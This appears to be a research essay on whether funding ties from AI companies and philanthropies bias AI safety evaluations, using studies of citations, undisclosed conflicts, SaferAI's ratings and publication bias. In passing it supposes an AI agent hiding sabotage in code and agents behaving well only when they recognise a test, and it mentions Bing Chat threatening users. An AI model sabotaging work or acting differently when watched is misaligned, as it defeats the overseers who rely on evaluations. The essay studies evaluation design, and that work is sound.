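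The contrast was clearer in other categories. Companies concentrated on alignment (making models follow human intentions) and on testing, while universities did far more on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to a belief among many researchers that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone with that belief might study alignment wherever they worked and whoever paid them. The study sorts papers by where the authors work, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Some university researchers may also have had company grants, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

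*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on AI evaluation by comparing 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' coverage of social impacts was sparse, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only the developers could give authoritative figures on matters such as running costs and the working conditions of content moderators. In interviews, developers said they gave these disclosures little priority unless they helped sell the product or a rule required them.

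This is reasonable evidence that developers and outsiders choose different things to evaluate, but it does not show what happens when a developer pays an outsider. Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because their study did not cover subjects such as biological weapons, which a verification agency would probably care about most.

### Who gets the money and the attention

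In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) made an early and influential attempt to count company ties in AI research. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the total rose to 32.

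Another 16 ethics researchers had not published enough information to classify. If none of them had taken company grants, the share with direct funding would be 39%. Company funding was equally common among ethics researchers and AI professors as a whole, at 58%, which counts against the idea that companies were singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla did not measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions, and their data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

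Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers without a declared funder.

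Two of the study's other claims are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than average, but papers in both of the other groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

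The study shows that other researchers notice company-funded work, possibly because companies can pay for large experiments and popular software tools. It does not show whether the findings favor the funders. The study's categories also fit AI safety poorly, because a grant from a non-profit counts as non-industry funding even if the donor's wealth consists of shares in an AI company.

A paper may omit its authors' ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a link to industry from only 20%. Of the 227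 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

Of the 80 academic journal editors that Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify, 34% also had at least one tie, and none of these ties appeared in the published papers. The researchers probably missed many others, because when they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Some of the ties were probably weak, though. A professor who had recently written one paper with a Google employee would count, even if the new paper was about Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed that two of them belong to a research centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft.

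Papers with industry ties were common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms behave. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring studies that blamed users, but the study cannot show that companies caused it. Company money might have changed what researchers chose to study, or companies might have picked researchers whose interests already suited them.

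A funder can skew a field's findings just by choosing which researchers to fund. Suppose 50 researchers use a method that finds a serious problem in 30% of AI models, and another 50 use a method that finds a serious problem in 10%. If each researcher publishes one study of one model, 20% of the studies will report a problem. If a funder then pays for the second group to publish two such studies each, the figure falls to about 17%, although nobody has changed a method or hidden a result. This could happen even if the funder were a philanthropy that sincerely believed the second method was better.

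### Do AI test results vary with the funder?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the nearest thing to a large comparison of AI test results, sorts about 102,000 results for 5,816 models by who reported them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

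The testers may have used different settings, as with OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, so these differences do not necessarily show bias. Readers often cannot tell, because developers rarely publish the settings needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* does not report who paid for the tests or whether developers' scores tended to be higher.

Developers have plenty of opportunity to make their models look better than they are. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the reports, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere, and they reran the rival models under the same conditions in only eight. A developer that copies scores can give its own model better settings than its rivals had, which is similar to testing a drug against a poor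 alternative.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs that developers report scores from favorable instruction wordings when testing embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. A model's score depends on how the tester words the instruction, and most models' published scores were above the median that the researchers obtained across different wordings. For example, if five reasonable wordings give scores of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68, a developer that publishes the 68 is reporting a real result, but most users will get a lower one. The developer may have kept the wording that worked best without meaning to mislead anyone.

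Research on medical AI offers a rare comparison of results by funder. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* combined studies of software that looks for broken bones in medical images. In the four studies with industry funding, the software caught 94% of fractures and correctly cleared 86% of images without one. In the 11 others, it caught 89% and cleared 90%. The industry-funded studies therefore found fewer missed fractures but more false alarms, and the two rates add up to almost the same total in each group (180 and 179). The sample is too small to rule out a modest sponsorship effect.

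Independent studies can be hard to find even for products on sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 38% of 131 studies of AI for analysing eye images were independent of the manufacturer.

A developer's tests can also produce higher scores for an honest reason. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for diagnosing fungal infections, notes that the people who built a tool are usually its most skilled users. Ordinary clinicians will make mistakes that the developers avoided. The same is likely true of frontier models, but their developers may not welcome the higher score. If a company's engineers are better than outsiders at getting a model to write attack code, their test will make the model look more dangerous.

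Evidence on whether funding affects how evaluators describe their results consists of individual cases. METR acknowledged that concern about companies' future cooperation had affected some of its drafting decisions. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Nobody appears to have checked whether conclusions match results across a large sample of AI evaluations, as Cochrane did for medicine.

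### When the industry also controls the data

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on technology companies differs from drug research because the companies generate and control most of the data. If a drug company publishes a doubtful trial, a university hospital can often run its own trial of the drug. Technology companies can influence research by funding it, by deciding who sees the data, and by choosing which of their own findings to publish.

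Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' examples come from social media. Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support allegations that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. In another case, Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But hate speech was also falling on other platforms after a peak in 2020. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had failed, so outsiders could not tell how many measures the company had tried.

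Companies can also change a product while researchers are studying it. During a joint study of the 2020 US election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. It did not disclose them when the results first appeared, so the journal's reviewers could not take them into account. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but this did not help because Meta made the changes.

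Another complaint is that companies can hold evidence of harm to a stricter statistical standard than evidence of benefit. In the election research, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions tested. The correction was good practice, but Meta's own research on the platform's benefits had used a looser standard, under which the same result would have counted as significant.

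These cases show that control of data can mislead outsiders, but not how often it does, because leaks and failed collaborations attract more attention than a company that shared complete data without trouble would. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that working with industry gives academics data they could not otherwise get, and they do not want to ban such collaboration.

The argument applies to some kinds of AI evaluation more than others. Outsiders can test any public model with new questions, and can run an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. Social media researchers cannot do the same, because they cannot create their own version of Facebook. But outsiders depend on the developer for unreleased models, training records and logs of how people use a product, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. An agency verifying limits on training would need much of this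 material.

### How to measure the effect for AI evaluation

A comparison like Cochrane's would be an inexpensive first step. Researchers could collect every published evaluation of a frontier model from the past few years and record who paid, who supplied credits or access, and where the evaluator's donors made their money. Readers who did not know the funder would then judge whether each result suited the developer and whether the summary matched the result. They would need clear rules, because a high score on a hacking test, for example, might help a company sell its model to security firms but weaken its claim that the model is safe.

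Comparing the findings of evaluators that take company money with those of evaluators that don't would probably not show whether funding changes the results. Evaluators that take company money may also have better access, more experience or different interests, and any of these could change what they find. The comparison would also leave out unpublished evaluations.

An experiment could separate these causes. A public body would prepare AI models with hidden flaws, so it would know what a good evaluation should find. It would then randomly assign evaluators to one of two arrangements. In the first, the developer would pay them and decide who got the next contract. In the second, an independent fund would pay them and award later contracts by lottery. Both groups would have the same budget, time and access, and the organisers would publish every report.

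The experiment could measure all three effects. Evaluators would first work on questions they chose themselves, which would show whether the arrangement changed their topics. They would then all run the same tests, and the organisers would count the hidden flaws each group found. Finally, readers who did not know who had paid would compare each summary with the underlying results.

Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose half the evaluations under the independent fund favoured the developer, and the effect was as big as Cochrane's estimate for drug trials. For an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 210 evaluations in each group. A basic outside audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so the total would be $126–252 million. Small assignments costing $20,000 each would reduce it to about $8.4 million. There are not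 420 evaluators to recruit, so each would have to do several assignments, preferably some under each arrangement.

Evaluators might also behave better because they knew they were in an experiment. To make the pressure realistic, developers would have to offer contracts that the evaluators wanted. The developers that put the most pressure on evaluators might also refuse to take part.

Philanthropic funding would need a separate test, because donors rarely order a particular evaluation. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving could award some grants by lottery among applicants it rated equally, then compare the winners' later work with the losers'. If the winners moved towards the funder's views and the losers did not, the money would probably be the cause. If neither group moved, any slant in the funded research would more likely come from the funder's choice of applicants. The comparison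 would have to account for losers who left the field for lack of money, since their absence would also be an effect of the funding.

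## Which way do critics say the money pushes, and how do the funded reply?

Some critics of these funding ties think the money protects AI companies from serious scrutiny. Others think it creates unwarranted fear of AI, or draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. Donors and the groups they fund have given several replies, some more convincing than others.

### Evaluators with the same donors and staff

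The AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1, has twelve member organisations. In 2026 it published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. In the letter, the Forum asked the companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's own members meet that standard. He was also the lead author of the research on undisclosed industry ties in social media studies.

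Bak-Coleman's evidence is a map of links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism, and the Forum's members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who co-founded and runs the Forum member Guidelight, has been OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre that effective altruist donors support, and director of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman considers such careers typical. In his view, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between all of them.

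To judge whether this matters, he uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of its staff's potential conflicts. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies.

The oil comparison fits Anthropic's employees much better than it fits Moskovitz and Tallinn, who made their first fortunes elsewhere and invested in Anthropic later, as a software billionaire might buy Shell shares. The employees' wealth is largely Anthropic stock, and their donations are about to grow.

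METR wrote its test for staff working on a particular risk assessment, and Bak-Coleman applies it to a whole field. Applying it more widely is fair, but the answer then depends on what the evaluators claim. Few readers would doubt METR's count of falsified records at OpenAI because one of its board members once advised Transluce. They might reasonably be more sceptical when the Forum recommends that AI companies bring in evaluators, since its members could get the work.

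Shared staff and donors also make agreement between evaluators less informative, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they learned the same method from the same people and overlook the same things, all three could miss it in as many as 100 of 1,000.

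Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that his complaint is about the structure, and that independence depends partly on whether the public believes in it. That standard is hard to meet because the field has so few experts that almost anyone qualified to test a frontier model has worked with somebody on his map.

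Some members also have fewer ties than others, and Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor took about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since sought donors outside the usual circle of funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Bak-Coleman built the map with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes, so it also needs checking.

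### Catastrophe and present harms

Scholars of AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Many of them think the money has made a more speculative subject look more important than it is.

The critics' most detailed account of how this could happen is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student group, reads a book about superintelligence and follows online forums on the subject. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and keeps up with safety research through the same forums. By then, the community has shaped her career and her idea of which risks are serious.

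Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that sustain this community: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that large donations, notably from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund (which the community outlasted), helped its ideas spread into companies, universities and government.

This convincingly describes how people come to share a belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true. Climate scientists also share values, conferences and funders. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their paper cannot show that safety money displaced research on present harms. Some of the donors might otherwise have given to malaria charities rather than to that research.

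Other critics go further. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue that contained the paper, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish, as Hendrix reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

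Berger responds that a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a lot of attention. He told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but no market or majority of voters behind them. He also thinks his colleagues were right, because they predicted the kind of thing that is now happening.

His argument is sound in principle, but it depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If AI has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, the expected toll is 10 million deaths, more than enough to put it ahead of most present harms. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected toll is 10,000. Donors to malaria charities can count the nets they paid for and the children who survived, but those trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe have to rely on expert judgement, and many of the experts belong to the community they fund. Transformer's *The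 perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths, including criticism from colleagues who do not share their assumptions, by building an intellectual world outside the universities.

The two subjects also overlap more than the dispute suggests. AI Now's article mentions that criminals have used Anthropic's Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Safety evaluators test for hacking ability, and the attack on Hugging Face was an actual break-in. The critics' complaint is therefore weak on cybersecurity but much stronger on bias, labour conditions and the effects of chatbots on their users, because money spent on hacking tests does little there.

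### Groups that want to stop the companies

Advocates of a pause in AI development think the money makes the field too gentle on AI companies. They say donors fund evaluations, technical research and voluntary policies, which companies can accept, but give too little to groups that would halt the companies' work. One of the best-known advocates is Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US.

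*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay explaining how this could happen without anyone planning it. Effective altruists take jobs at AI companies and become rich when the companies succeed. They then donate through charities they already know, whose staff share their views about what is useful. The donors fund work compatible with the companies' survival because they sincerely believe in it, and groups that want to shut the companies down have to find other funders.

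The newsletter also describes Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers. Coefficient Giving turned down its request for $1 million, and Coordinal's founder later described the field as having "effectively one big funder", which an applicant had to convince. He is not a neutral source, since his request was rejected, and Coordinal did not campaign against AI companies. But his account shows how much a single refusal can matter, and a pause campaign would face the same funder.

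The main counterexample is Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also wants to restrict AI development. He has given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Fortune, 2020), which later drafted the treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence.

But Tallinn's fund is small, and the rest of the field is growing quickly. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that it provided about 6% of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and will provide less than 2% in 2026. If other donors don't share his enthusiasm for restrictions, groups that campaign for them will get a shrinking share of the field's money even if Tallinn never changes his mind.

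Even a shrinking share would not prove that the donors were protecting their investments. A grantmaker could turn down a pause campaign because she thought governments would never agree to a pause, or because she expected a badly designed one to help the least careful developers. To tell these motives apart, outsiders would need to see the rejected applications and the donors' reasons. Comparing the budgets of groups that call for binding limits with those of other safety groups over several years would be a simpler first check.

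### The charge of manufactured alarm

Opponents of AI regulation draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same network. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise frightening incidents, philanthropies subsidise the journalists who report them, and public fear then strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, worries that whoever defines "safe" AI will also decide what AI systems may tell people.

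In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited it.

The foundation has a reasonable point about incentives. An evaluator that finds nothing worrying gives donors less reason to renew its grant, and those who call for inspections of AI companies would often carry them out themselves. Some of the journalism does depend on the same donors, as Transformer's disclosures show.

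But much of its evidence concerns people's politics. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. It also describes at length how Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in setting rules for AI, once proposed ways to limit the reach of Donald Trump's Facebook posts, such as delaying them for seven days. Ovadya's proposals are relevant to a debate about speech but have little bearing on whether a test of hacking ability is accurate. The foundation also notes that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. That might make RAND cautious about offending officials, but it doesn't explain why METR would exaggerate.

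Epoch AI, which depends mostly on donors, published low FrontierMath scores for both o3 and Grok 4, and its figure for o3 was well below OpenAI's. These results count against the idea that funders reward alarm above everything else, because an evaluator trying to frighten the public about AI's progress would have preferred higher scores. The two cases don't rule out exaggeration elsewhere, particularly in how groups describe rare incidents.

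### How the general defences hold up

Berger says Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and the same is probably true of many other groups. But readers can't judge from this how far to trust the results, because a test can be slanted and still be better than no test.

But if groups exist only because one funder chose to support them, that funder has a great deal of influence over which questions anyone asks. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient has increasingly looked for gaps in the field, recruited founders and helped them start organisations to fill those gaps. One newly hired grantmaker could direct more than $30 million in their first year. The founders may be excellent, but no comparison of the field's findings can include the work that unfunded people would have done on other questions.

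Berger also argues that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. This is a good reason not to wait for them, especially since he does not want companies to regulate themselves. But governments can change salaries and working conditions, so the problem may not last, and UK AISI has already tested models and run a large grant programme. Philanthropies may make the problem worse if the groups they fund offer government testers better pay, although nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

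A third answer is that the donors cared about AI safety before it could make them money. Berger says his organisation took up the subject about ten years ago, when most people found it strange. According to Fortune, Tallinn was funding research on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by 2020, before Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that neither donor adopted the cause to protect a stake in Anthropic.

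It is weaker evidence that their judgement has stayed the same since. A person can begin with a sincere belief, invest because of it, and later find it harder to conclude that the investment was a mistake. Fortune also described Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI, so his ties to AI companies predate Anthropic. The defence will apply to a smaller share of the field each year, because much of the new money will come from people who got rich by working at Anthropic.

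The most direct defence is that grantees often criticise the companies in public. When people doubted this, a staff member at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied with about 30 examples that a colleague had collected. Most were social media posts by staff and grantees. The colleague also noted that several grantees had graded companies for a safety index and several had signed an open letter defending AI workers' right to warn the public about risks.

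Readers soon pointed out that two of the examples came from journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. The staff member acknowledged the error. A reader also questioned the inclusion of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, but Open Philanthropy had funded that organisation in 2022.

Even with the two journalists removed, the list disproves any claim that grantees never criticise AI companies, but it can't show how often they hold back. The staff member called it a convenience sample, meaning that the colleague took examples that were easy to find and did not count the grantees who had stayed silent. Researchers also risk less by writing a sharp post than by publishing a critical report on a company whose models they need to test. A better study would take all grantees and compare them with similar researchers who had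 other funding. It would also count criticism of Anthropic separately from criticism of its rivals, because the present list would not reveal whether grantees criticised OpenAI freely and Anthropic rarely.

### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes ratings of how AI companies manage risk, which both sides can cite. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, also supports SaferAI, and SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats this as a serious conflict of interest but adds that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7.

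Tallinn was not SaferAI's only major funder. Chow reports in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that most of its money came from him and from Founders Pledge, a non-profit through which entrepreneurs give to charity. SaferAI's full list of donors is not public, which is awkward for an organisation that marks companies on their transparency. On Manifund, a website where donors explain the grants they make, SaferAI is said to have several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field that it cannot name in full. One donor there was Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another evaluator.

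The claim of three downgrades is also doubtful. Three scores allow only two falls, and the second is not a fair comparison because SaferAI changed its method. Its first ratings, in October 2024, considered everything the companies had published. Since then, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI has rated only the companies' formal safety policies. It now uses 65 criteria and gives the result as a percentage. Anthropic's 34% converts to 1.7 out of 5, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier scores. Anthropic had scored 35% under the new method in July 2025, so the only later fall on the same scale was one percentage point.

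The move from 2.2 to 1.9 may well have been a real downgrade, but the record is much weaker evidence of SaferAI's independence than "three downgrades" suggests. The content of the ratings is better evidence. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI found weak practices even at companies that advertise their concern for safety, and named Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also gave all twelve companies, including Anthropic, a score of zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference.

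Anthropic's first place is fragile too. The overall score is the average of four parts.

| Part of the score | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% |

Anthropic leads by one point because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three parts sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Stelling and colleagues report OpenAI's governance score as 35% in their results table but 39% in their discussion. This looks like an editing slip, but at 39% the two companies would tie.

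SaferAI's tie to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is more direct than the one to Tallinn. SaferAI helped G42 write its safety policy, then ranked that policy third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this tie in footnotes. G42 may have earned its rank, since it promises yearly external audits and has a formal risk committee, but it also had help from the people who would rate its policy.

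Funding may also influence tone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. The change came too late to affect the scores, but Stelling and colleagues mention it as an example of a company explaining a revision openly, in contrast to xAI and Google DeepMind, whose revisions weakened commitments without a clear explanation. The distinction is accurate and useful. A harsher reader might have put more emphasis on what Anthropic gave up, and the scores do not show whether funding affected that choice of emphasis.

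Another index gives the result only a little support. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, also ranked Anthropic first, with 2.66 points to OpenAI's 2.28. That index covers more than written policies, so it supports the general picture of Anthropic as a relatively careful company. But Tallinn sits on the institute's board (Future of Life Institute, *Our people*), so anyone who suspects his influence at SaferAI would have the same reason to suspect it there.

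But SaferAI has made its work unusually easy to check by publishing a score, quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Someone with no link to either company could re-mark the 130 that concern Anthropic and OpenAI without asking for access. If the new marks repeatedly favoured OpenAI, that would cast doubt on SaferAI's ranking, whatever the cause. If they matched SaferAI's, Tallinn's money would be a poor reason to reject the ranking.

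### Why opposite accusations do not cancel out

The criticisms are mostly about different things and could all be right at once, so attacks from both sides don't show that an organisation is near the truth, though organisations often take them that way. A field could focus on catastrophe and neglect present harms, exaggerate how close the catastrophe is, and still recommend that companies keep building under the supervision of evaluators who share the same donors. Elmore and the Foundation for Freedom Online would both object to such a field, for different reasons.

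Errors in opposite directions can also each do damage. Suppose evaluators estimated the danger from AI-assisted hacking at twice its true level and the danger from poor security at AI companies at half its true level. A government that relied on these estimates would restrict too many models and leave too many companies open to theft, even if the evaluators seemed about right on average.

The direction of a bias also affects how much we can learn from a finding. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and an unbiased evaluator passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. A model it passes has an 82% chance of being safe. Suppose another evaluator wants to please the developer and passes 95% of the safe models and 50% of the dangerous ones. Its approval is weaker evidence, but a model it passes still has about a 66% chance of being safe. A model it fails has a 91% chance of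 being dangerous, slightly higher than the 89% for the unbiased evaluator, because it is more reluctant to fail models.

The reverse is true of an evaluator that profits from alarm, whose warnings deserve more suspicion and whose reassurances deserve more trust. A reader who knows that a tie exists but not which way it pushes therefore can't just discount every finding. Discarding the findings would be worse still, because even the biased evaluator in this example is more accurate than a coin toss.

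The sensible response to a funding tie is to check the work, starting with the findings that suit the funder and would do the most harm if wrong. The same applies to the critics, some of whom have causes of their own. Bak-Coleman's map and the newsletter's account of SaferAI both raised good questions, but answering them required checking SaferAI's scores and other underlying details.

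## How could research with these ties become an agency's settled science?

A verification agency could not repeat every study each time it had to rule on a training run, so a bias in today's research could get into its rules. This could happen in five steps, none of which requires anyone to lie. Funders choose which questions to pay for, some results go unpublished, a few tests become standard, experts with ties of their own judge the evidence, and the finished rule is hard to reopen.

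Suppose the agency wants a test for sabotage. An AI agent does 1,000 routine programming jobs, each of which gives it a chance to hide a flaw in the code. If it hides a flaw in no more than one job, it passes, and its developer may train a larger model. The agency needs to know how far it can trust a pass.

### Which questions get funded

A company that uses AI agents to write software would pay to learn whether the test catches sabotage in programming. It has less reason to ask whether the same agents would tamper with hospital records, or whether they behave well only because they recognise the test. After a few years, the agency might have 40 good studies of programming and none of hospitals or test recognition. It could then wrongly assume that all three questions had been answered thoroughly.

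Funders often choose the research subject in advance. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, notes that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 specifically for work on the alignment and safety of "superhuman AI systems". A researcher who wanted to study errors in ordinary chatbots would have needed other funding.

Some subjects are also harder to measure, regardless of who funds the research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of prejudice in language models. Researchers can easily count openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train a model to stop making them. The model may still associate the group with worse jobs or worse character, which takes much more work to detect. A funder that wants quick, clear results will tend to fund research that counts hostile statements rather than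 research on these associations.

The agency could correct for this by listing its questions before it reads the literature, then paying for studies of any the literature doesn't answer. The UN's scientific panel on AI cannot pay for such studies, because the resolution that created it, UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), confines it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for a limit of this kind in its comments on a draft (ICC (2025)). There is a sensible case for the limit, since 40 part-time experts can't do the work of a laboratory. But it leaves the panel dependent on research that others chose to fund, and when the panel finds a gap, it can only report it.

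### Which results get published

A company can withhold a result by refusing permission to publish, as some of METR's agreements allowed, or by saying nothing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers also leave results unpublished without any pressure, because a paper about a test that didn't work is less interesting.

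Suppose researchers run 40 studies of the sabotage test. Half the studies support it and half do not, but the supportive ones are twice as likely to be published.

| Result | Studies done | Share published | Studies the panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the test | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Does not support it | 20 | 45% | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 67.5% | 27 |

The panel sees 18 studies in favour and 9 against, so support appears to be 67% when it is 50%. All 27 studies can be accurate, so checking them for fraud or poor methods would not reveal the problem.

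If researchers had to list each study in a public register before starting it, the panel would know that 13 results were missing. The true share of results supporting the test would be 31 out of 40 (78%) if all 13 supported it, and 18 out of 40 (45%) if none did. The panel would then know that the published results could not settle the matter, and whom to ask for the rest. If it also learned the publication rates for supporting and non-supporting results, it could divide 18 by 0.9 and 9 by 0.45 to recover the original 20 of each. A register would not help with tests that companies ran privately and never listed.

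### How much 27 similar studies are worth

Studies that share methods and funders can share mistakes, as evaluators can. So 27 such studies might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, though the panel might still find their number reassuring.

Statisticians have a standard formula for this. Suppose each of *n* studies estimates the same quantity, and the errors have variance σ² (the average squared size of an error). If the errors are unrelated, the average of all the studies has a variance of σ²/*n*, so it becomes more precise as studies accumulate. Now suppose any two errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the sum then includes σ² for each of the *n* studies, plus ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

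σ²/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

An average of *m* unrelated studies would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many unrelated studies would be equally precise:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For 27 studies and a correlation of 0.3, this is 27 / (1 + 26 × 0.3) = 27 / 8.8, or about three.

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme, but it greatly limits what the panel can conclude. If half of all studies support the test, two studies chosen at random will agree 65% of the time, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The rough margin of error on the 67% would be 18 percentage points either way with 27 unrelated studies, but it is about 53 points with the equivalent of three, so the panel can rule out almost no level of support.

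More of the same research would add little, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, however many studies there are. Another 100 similar studies would raise *m* from 3.1 to 3.3. Five studies whose errors were unrelated to each other's or to those of the existing studies would raise it by five. An agency with a limited budget should therefore pay for a few studies by people with different methods and funders before it pays for a large programme.

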